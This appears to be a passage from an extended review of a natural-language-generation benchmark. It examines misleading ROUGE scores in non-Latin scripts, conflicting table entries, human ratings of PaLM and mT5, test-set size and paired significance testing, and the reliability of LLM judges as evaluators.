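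The human ratings in *SEAHORSE* partly support the claim that prompting loses more quality relative to finetuning outside English. On XL-Sum, raters judged that finetuned PaLM covered an article's main ideas more often than one-shot PaLM in Russian (83 percent against 66), Turkish (83 against 72) and Vietnamese (67 against 43). One-shot PaLM did better in English (68 against 59) and slightly better in Spanish.

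### Misleading scores across scripts

A model that can't write the required script can still get a respectable ROUGE-L score. On Arabic news, finetuned T5 scored 15.2 on ROUGE-L but only 0.2 on ChrF, which counts shared runs of characters. In Bengali, T5 scored higher than one-shot PaLM on ROUGE-L (10.2 vs. 6.9), but much lower on ChrF (0.0 vs. 12.7) and BLEURT (3.6 vs. 41.8).

T5 probably fails in some languages because its vocabulary, the fixed set of tokens from which it builds text, lacks the characters of their scripts. Ordinary finetuning can't add them. T5's ChrF scores fit this explanation. They are 1.2 or lower in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Telugu and Thai, about 20 in Russian and in Vietnamese, which uses many accented letters, and 50.5 in German. ST-MoE and LongT5 fail in the same seven languages. Digits, punctuation and other pieces that texts in any script can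 share probably raised these models' ROUGE-L scores.

The two data-to-text tasks outside English show the same problem less obviously, because T5's ROUGE-L scores there look normal.

| Task | ROUGE-L, T5 | ROUGE-L, mT5 | ChrF, T5 | ChrF, mT5 | BLEURT, T5 | BLEURT, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic XL-Sum | 15.2 | 42.3 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 3.5 | 53.0 |
| Czech Restaurant | 45.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 44.1 | 51.8 | 72.9 |
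| Russian WebNLG | 41.2 | 41.1 | 31.8 | 63.5 | 29.8 | 78.4 |

In Czech, T5 scores six points higher than mT5 on ROUGE-L but almost six points lower on ChrF. On Russian WebNLG, LongT5 has the highest ROUGE-L of all ten settings, 41.6, but its BLEURT score is only 29.9, while both finetuned PaLM models and mT5 score above 77. A reader who relied on the paper's main results table would therefore choose the wrong model for Russian WebNLG.

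### Conflicting entries in the tables

Two of PaLM's finetuned results conflict between metrics in a way that differences in script can't explain. On the Vietnamese-to-English task, PaLM scored 32.9 on ROUGE-L, the highest of any model, but 0.4 on ROUGE-2. mT5, with a slightly lower ROUGE-L, scored 14.8 on ROUGE-2. PaLM's ChrF and BLEURT scores are also far below mT5's and almost equal to its scores on the Spanish-to-English task, so the team may have scored the wrong outputs or copied the wrong row. Maynez and colleagues count PaLM as the best model on three of the four cross-lingual tasks, and one of those wins depends on this entry.

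The other conflict is in Spanish MLSum, where PaLM scores 24.5 on ROUGE-L but 0.7 on ROUGE-2 and 6.3 on BLEURT. In SEAHORSE, raters found 99 percent of finetuned PaLM's summaries for the same dataset comprehensible but only 2 percent grammatical. One-shot PaLM's grammar score was also low, at 27 percent. A fault in how the researchers processed PaLM's Spanish text could have caused both results, but neither paper explains them.

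The English WikiLingua and Spanish-to-English tasks cannot be used to compare models, because every model has a ROUGE-2 score below 1 on both. The ROUGE-L scores on English WikiLingua were also suspiciously low. The low scores more likely come from articles being paired with the wrong references in the benchmark's version than from a flaw in the original dataset, since SEAHORSE's raters judged that 59 percent of the English WikiLingua references captured their article's main ideas.

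### Human ratings of PaLM and mT5

Six tasks with non-English output appear in both SEAHORSE and the benchmark. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the references and for the finetuned versions of mT5 and the large PaLM.

| Task | Main ideas, references | Main ideas, mT5 | Main ideas, PaLM | Concise, references | Concise, mT5 | Concise, PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German MLSum | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
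| Spanish MLSum | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Russian XL-Sum | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Spanish XL-Sum | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Turkish XL-Sum | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Vietnamese XL-Sum | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

PaLM beat mT5 on conciseness and attribution in all six tasks and on main ideas in five. Its leads on attribution ranged from 8 to 24 percentage points. Yet mT5 had the higher ROUGE-L on three of the tasks, and PaLM's leads on the other three were tiny.

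The ratings of the references may explain why ROUGE-L didn't show the difference. mT5's shares are within six points of the references' on both questions in every task. It seems to have learned to write summaries much like the references, including their weaknesses. PaLM often did better than the references, but ROUGE-L can't measure that because it scores overlap with them.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because SEAHORSE's mT5 took at most 1,024 tokens of an article as input, while PaLM took up to 2,048. SEAHORSE also includes none of the languages in which mT5 had its widest ROUGE-L leads, such as Korean and Bengali, so human raters might still agree with the metrics in those languages.

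### Later work on generation in other languages

The benchmark's finetuned models had training examples in every language they were tested on, but developers often lack such examples. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Multilingual Summarization*, Whitehouse, Huot and colleagues (2023) finetuned a small version of PaLM 2, PaLM's successor, on only the English examples in XL-Sum. When they updated all the model's parameters, it averaged 5.2 on ROUGE-L in the other languages. With low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, it averaged 21.1. The English scores were almost equal, at 32.6 and 32.2. Full finetuning on English apparently damaged the model's ability to summarize in other languages, which testing only in English would not have revealed.

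Another option is to generate English and translate it. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison in Spanish. One team finetuned Llama 2 directly in Spanish, while another finetuned Mistral to write English and translated the output. On inputs like those in WebNLG, raters scored the direct system at 6.09 out of 7 for including all the information and the translated one at 5.88. In English, the first team's system scored lower than the second's, at 4.77 against 5.44. Sedoc and colleagues recommend finetuning directly in Spanish, although the advantage was small and the two systems used different base models. The human evaluation for Swahili was still running when they published.

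More recent models also performed worse outside English. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had six large language models from 2024 summarize 150 English documents and their Chinese translations. Human annotators, with help from language models, checked the summaries sentence by sentence. All six were less faithful to the source in Chinese, by 5.9 to 8.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's faithfulness score fell from 86.1 to 78.4 percent, and that of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, from 88.0 to 80.3. Chinese is not short of training data, so scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Translation errors may have contributed, because bilingual reviewers corrected only the translated sentences that a language model had flagged.

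### Later work on judging other languages

Researchers also have less evidence about which metrics work outside English. In *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty criticized earlier studies for covering too few languages and mostly testing overlap metrics. They noted that a 2024 study by Forde and colleagues evaluated only three languages. They tested eight, chosen to represent four types of word structure, and found that automatic scores still correlated fairly weakly with human judgments.

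LLM judges, language models that rate texts, also perform worse in some languages than in others. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, compared ten judges' scores with human scores in seven languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation with human scores was 0.77 in English and 0.67 in Telugu, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The larger Llama 3.1 model's was 0.71 in English and 0.49 in Telugu. Nine of the ten judges did worst in Telugu and the tenth in Bengali. The test set uses the same human score for a text in every language, so flaws in the translations could account for some of the difference.

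In *SteerEval*, Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested open models as judges against SEAHORSE's ratings in five languages and found much weaker agreement. One method scores a summary by the probability that a model assigns to its words. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, these scores had an average correlation with the ratings of 0.27 in Russian, 0.14 in Vietnamese and 0.02 in German. Neither scarce training data nor noisy ratings easily explains the German result, because German has plenty of training data and SEAHORSE's German raters agreed with one another slightly more often than raters in any other language. Adjusting the model's internal activations along a direction linking other languages to English helped only slightly, raising the Russian correlation to 0.28.

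Training a metric on human ratings has worked better. SEAHORSE finetuned mT5 on its ratings, and the resulting metrics reached correlations between 0.45 and 0.86 on the six questions. It then applied the attribution metric, without further training, to a separate set of rated summaries in 45 languages, most of which were absent from its own data. The metric's correlation with the human ratings there was 0.52, about the same as that of a metric trained on that dataset.

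## How many examples, which metrics, and the paper's advice

### The test-size experiment

Scoring every model on every test example is expensive, so Maynez and colleagues checked whether a random part of each test set would be enough to rank the ten settings. For each task, they:

1. drew n examples at random, with n between 50 and 7,500, and collected all ten settings' scores on them;
2. ran a Wilcoxon rank-sum test on each of the 45 possible pairs of settings;
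3. repeated both steps many times and recorded how often the test told a pair apart, meaning that it gave a p-value below 0.05.

The paper's text describes counting the pairs that the test did not tell apart, but its figures plot the opposite.

The rank-sum test pools the scores of two models, ranks them, and checks whether one model's outputs have more of the high ranks than chance would explain. With n outputs from each model, it can detect a difference roughly when a random output from the better model has a probability of at least 0.5 + 0.8/√n of outscoring a random output from the other. This threshold is 58 percent with 100 examples and 53.6 percent with 500. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many examples.

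Maynez and colleagues conclude that 500 examples give stable rankings for most datasets and 100 are enough for some. The table gives the share of pairs told apart on nine of the 27 tasks.

| Task | 100 examples | 500 examples | Largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian WebNLG | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.65 (1,000) |
| ToTTo | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.83 (7,500) |
| E2E | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.80 (3,000) |
| German MLSum | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 (7,500) |
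| English XL-Sum | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.98 (7,500) |
| XSum | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 (1,000) |
| Hindi XL-Sum | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 (7,500) |
| Arabic XL-Sum | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 (3,000) |
| Turkish to English | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 (750) |

At 500 examples, the share of pairs the test can distinguish reaches 0.80 on 19 of the 27 tasks, but 0.95 on none. Even with the largest samples, it reaches 0.95 on only five. The claim is true if a share of 0.80 is enough to call a ranking stable, but that share leaves nine of the 45 pairs undecided, so the ranking of the ten settings is incomplete.

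Many of the pairs were also easy to separate. Of the 45 pairs, 24 compare a one-shot setting with a finetuned one, and the gaps between these are usually wide. Separating only those 24 would give a share of 0.53. On E2E, adding the five one-shot pairs with clearly different averages raises the share to 0.64, close to the 0.66 measured at 500 examples, so the test separated almost none of the finetuned models from each other. Similarly, nine tasks reach 0.80 with only 100 examples, but six of these are in languages whose scripts three of the finetuned models can't write.

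The ToTTo result is harder to explain. 29 of its pairs differ by more than ten points in average ROUGE-L or ChrF, and 500 examples should separate nearly all of them. The share should then be at least 0.64, not 0.59. Maynez and colleagues don't name the metric whose scores they tested, so readers can't tell why the figures differ.

A later paper on smaller test sets, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025), defines stability more strictly. It takes pairs of models with a given difference in accuracy and measures how often a subset ranks them in the same order as the full benchmark. A subset counts as reliable for such pairs if it does so at least 80 percent of the time. This shows which comparisons a subset can support, whereas an average over all pairs can hide poor results on the difficult ones. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, no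 method of choosing ten examples correctly ranked models two points apart more than 65 percent of the time. With 500 examples, even random selection did so over 90 percent of the time. Reliably ranking models of similar ability often took about 250 examples, and at that size random selection did about as well as more elaborate methods. These benchmarks have correct answers, so the numbers may not transfer to ROUGE scores, but they make 500 a reasonable starting point.

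A subset that ranks models well can still give inaccurate scores. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that most random subsets give scores close to those on the full benchmark, but a few are far off. Models tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores. This shift largely cancels out when two models are compared on the same subset, but it matters when a developer compares a new model's score with an older model's score from a different subset. Ling and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing many subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool.

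### Comparing outputs on the same inputs

The rank-sum test treats the two models' scores as unrelated samples, although both models wrote about the same inputs. If one model beats the other by one point on every article, the test can still miss the gap, because scores vary far more between articles than between the models. A paired test, such as Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, uses the difference on each article and would detect the gap.

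Miller (2024) recommends paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* as a "free" gain in precision. The difference between two models' average scores on n examples has variance (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B))/n, and an unpaired analysis ignores the covariance. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so half as many examples give the same precision. The benchmark's experiment therefore probably understates how well 500 examples can distinguish models.

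Generating several outputs for each example can also make smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4. In Gehrmann's benchmark, PaLM and LaMDA sampled their outputs at random, so part of the variation in their scores came from sampling, and averaging over repeated outputs would have reduced it.

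None of these tests covers the choice of prompt, so a ranking that holds across random subsets might still change with another wording.

### More tasks with fewer examples

Maynez and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed number of examples among more tasks instead of using more examples per task, and they support this with a thought experiment. Suppose a task ranks two models wrongly 5 percent of the time with 1,000 examples and 10 percent of the time with 500. A developer who can run 1,000 examples in total could use one task, with a 5 percent risk of error, or two tasks with 500 examples each. If the errors are independent, both tasks are wrong only 1 percent of the time.

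But exactly one of the two tasks is wrong 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), as Maynez and colleagues acknowledge. The tasks then disagree, and the developer doesn't know which result to trust. Choosing by coin toss in those cases brings the total risk to 1 + 9 = 10 percent, twice that of the single large task.

They reply that the argument extends to a whole portfolio of tasks, as in financial investment. If three tasks each give the wrong result with probability p, a majority vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is below 5 percent only if p is below about 13.5 percent. With 500 examples per task, the majority is wrong just 2.8 percent of the time, but this requires 1,500 examples in total. Splitting the original 1,000 across three tasks leaves 333 for each. If the risk keeps growing in inverse proportion to the number of examples, as it did between 1,000 and 500, each task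 is then wrong 15 percent of the time and the majority 6.1 percent. Splitting them across five tasks, with 200 examples each, raises the majority's error rate to about 10 percent.

So the calculation doesn't favor more tasks on a fixed budget. A better reason to use several is that any one task may be faulty or unrepresentative, and adding examples to it would only make the wrong answer more certain. The benchmark's English WikiLingua task, on which every model scored suspiciously low, would be useless at any size. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, also supports using a broad set. Larger sets of tasks produced rankings closer to the full suite's, and a moderate random search through sets of 10 to 20 tasks found selections that favored different algorithms.

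The portfolio argument also depends on errors being independent across tasks. The 14 XL-Sum tasks share a publisher and a style of reference, and ROUGE penalizes long outputs on all of them. Maynez and colleagues give the risk from metrics as another reason to diversify, but adding tasks can't cancel a bias that every task shares.

### Agreement between metrics

Maynez and colleagues ranked the six finetuned models by ROUGE-L, BLEURT and ChrF, then calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. They report high correlations on most datasets and lower ones where the models score alike, either because the task is saturated, as with ToTTo, or because every model does badly, as with Spanish-to-English WikiLingua.

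The score tables suggest that low agreement between metrics can also mean that one of them has failed. ROUGE-L and ChrF correlate at 0.94 on both ToTTo and English XL-Sum, so BLEURT must cause most of the disagreement on ToTTo. The correlation between ROUGE-L and ChrF falls to 0.58 on the Czech task and 0.14 on Russian WebNLG. On the Russian task, five of the six models score within about a point of one another on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L didn't detect that some of them couldn't write Russian properly, so their similar scores could be mistaken for saturation. Finding out whether a metric has failed requires reading some outputs.

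The metrics' high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three score outputs against the same references and can agree on the wrong ranking if those references are poor. The comparison also left out the one-shot settings, where irregular output lengths are most likely to make overlap metrics and BLEURT disagree.

### The four recommendations

The paper condenses its advice for developers into four steps:

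1. Decide whether to prompt or finetune. If finetuned models keep changing places on a task, it may be saturated, and prompting will reveal more. Developers who finetune should include an encoder-decoder baseline, because these models did well despite their small size.
2. When prompting, keep the prompt plain, pick the worked examples at random, and control for unusually long outputs. Besides favoring the model it was refined on, an elaborate prompt creates unrealistic expectations of what an ordinary user will get.
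3. Use the smallest test set that ranks the systems consistently, and spend the savings on more datasets.
4. Choose metrics that rank systems consistently. Don't use overlap metrics for prompted models without correcting for length, and use human raters to compare prompted models with finetuned ones.

The last piece of advice undercuts the test-size experiment. More than half of the pairs in that experiment compare a one-shot setting with a finetuned one, a comparison that Maynez and colleagues say needs human raters. If a metric ranks those pairs consistently, its results are repeatable, but the ranking may still be incorrect.

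Gehrmann and his colleagues say that automatic metrics agree well with people when ranking systems but are "essentially meaningless" for single outputs, so they draw no conclusions about whether a model is useful. They support the claim about rankings with a 2021 study of machine translation by Kocmi and colleagues, although their own benchmark excludes translation. In summarization, the *SEAHORSE* ratings contradicted ROUGE's ranking of PaLM and mT5 in several languages, so the claim needs checking for each task.

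Apart from the reliance on a single prompt, they acknowledge that a prompted model's pretraining data may have included the test data, which outsiders can't rule out without access to it. They also don't know how far their findings apply to the wider range of uses that ChatGPT opened up.

### Evaluation practice since 2023

Researchers have only partly followed this advice. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analyzed the 3,334 that dealt with the 30 most common text-generation tasks. About 95 percent of these used automatic metrics, and ROUGE and BERTScore were still the dominant metrics for summarization. The share using LLM judges, which Maynez and colleagues had not considered, rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to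 46 percent in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent.

After controlling for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so judges don't seem to be simply replacing people. But only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge validated it against human judgments. In a sample of 70 papers that the researchers checked by hand, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

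Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, gives a reason to distrust overlap metrics more than Maynez and colleagues did. Models can sometimes write better than the people who wrote the references, as raters found with finetuned PaLM in *SEAHORSE*, and correcting for length doesn't solve that problem. Reiter also reports that researchers increasingly ask experts to mark specific errors instead of giving ratings, and that some keep test data private so models can't memorize it.

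Five hundred examples may be enough to rank two systems by average quality but too few to reveal the rare failures that concern Reiter. A medical system that gives harmful output in 0.1 percent of cases is unacceptable, but a random sample of 500 cases has a 61 percent chance of containing no such output.

The 2025 GEM workshop, which Gehrmann co-chaired, took up several of the paper's concerns. According to ACL's *Proceedings of the GEM² Workshop* (2025), the organizers introduced two large datasets, DOVE and DataDecide, to encourage research on more efficient benchmarking and on how much results depend on the prompt. Because human ratings can also be unreliable, the program included eight reports on attempts to reproduce earlier human evaluations. Reiter's keynote called for studies of real-world impact, which the benchmark does not cover.

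### Applying the advice to LLM judges

An LLM judge can rate a text without a reference, so it doesn't penalize a text for differing in style from one. Length may also matter less. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict, though they used only one set of instructions. The advice to control for length is less pressing with judges than with ROUGE, but developers have to control for the order of the responses. Two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts when tested again but strongly favored one position.

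Those two judges would pass a test of consistency, which is the main criterion in the paper's third and fourth steps. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show the problem for whole rankings. Five judges compared responses from nine chat systems in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each judge's ranking matched the users'. Tau was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. The median was 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8 that the researchers had set in advance for stable rankings. This undermines the hope, which Maynez and colleagues held for metrics, that errors on single outputs will even out across a system.

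More verdicts didn't solve the problem. The two best-matched judges reliably agreed with the users' overall preference on 22 of 23 pairs of systems after 25 verdicts. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts. A developer who followed the advice to use the smallest consistent test set could stop early with a good judge, but a bad judge could lead them to trust a wrong result. With only nine systems and one user's vote per case, the study can't show which judge was right about quality, but it shows that the choice of judge can decide the ranking.

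Using several tasks is still good advice, because a judge that does well on one may do poorly on another. In Norman and colleagues' study, 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks when ranked by agreement with the correct or human-chosen answers. But as with ROUGE, adding tasks doesn't remove a bias that affects the judge's scores on all of them. The validation should also match the judge's purpose, because *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that the judges that perform best on single outputs are often not the ones that rank whole systems best.

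Maynez and colleagues recommended human raters only for comparisons between prompted and finetuned models. That advice applies more widely to LLM judges than to the metrics it was written for, because a judge can be biased in any comparison. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because such a judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias looks significant.

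Arawjo's remedy needs only a few human ratings. People rate a random sample of the outputs, and the researcher calculates how far the judge's scores differ from theirs and uses that difference to correct the result for the full set. Suppose a judge puts one model six points ahead on 1,000 outputs, but overstates its lead by four points on the 50 that people also rated. The corrected lead is two points, with a margin of error that reflects the small human sample. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-rated items, and one demonstration uses 25.

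This makes human evaluation more affordable. When people do all the rating, choosing the examples carefully can cut the cost further. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025), selecting machine translation examples this way took only 70 percent as many annotations as random sampling to produce the same ranking of models.
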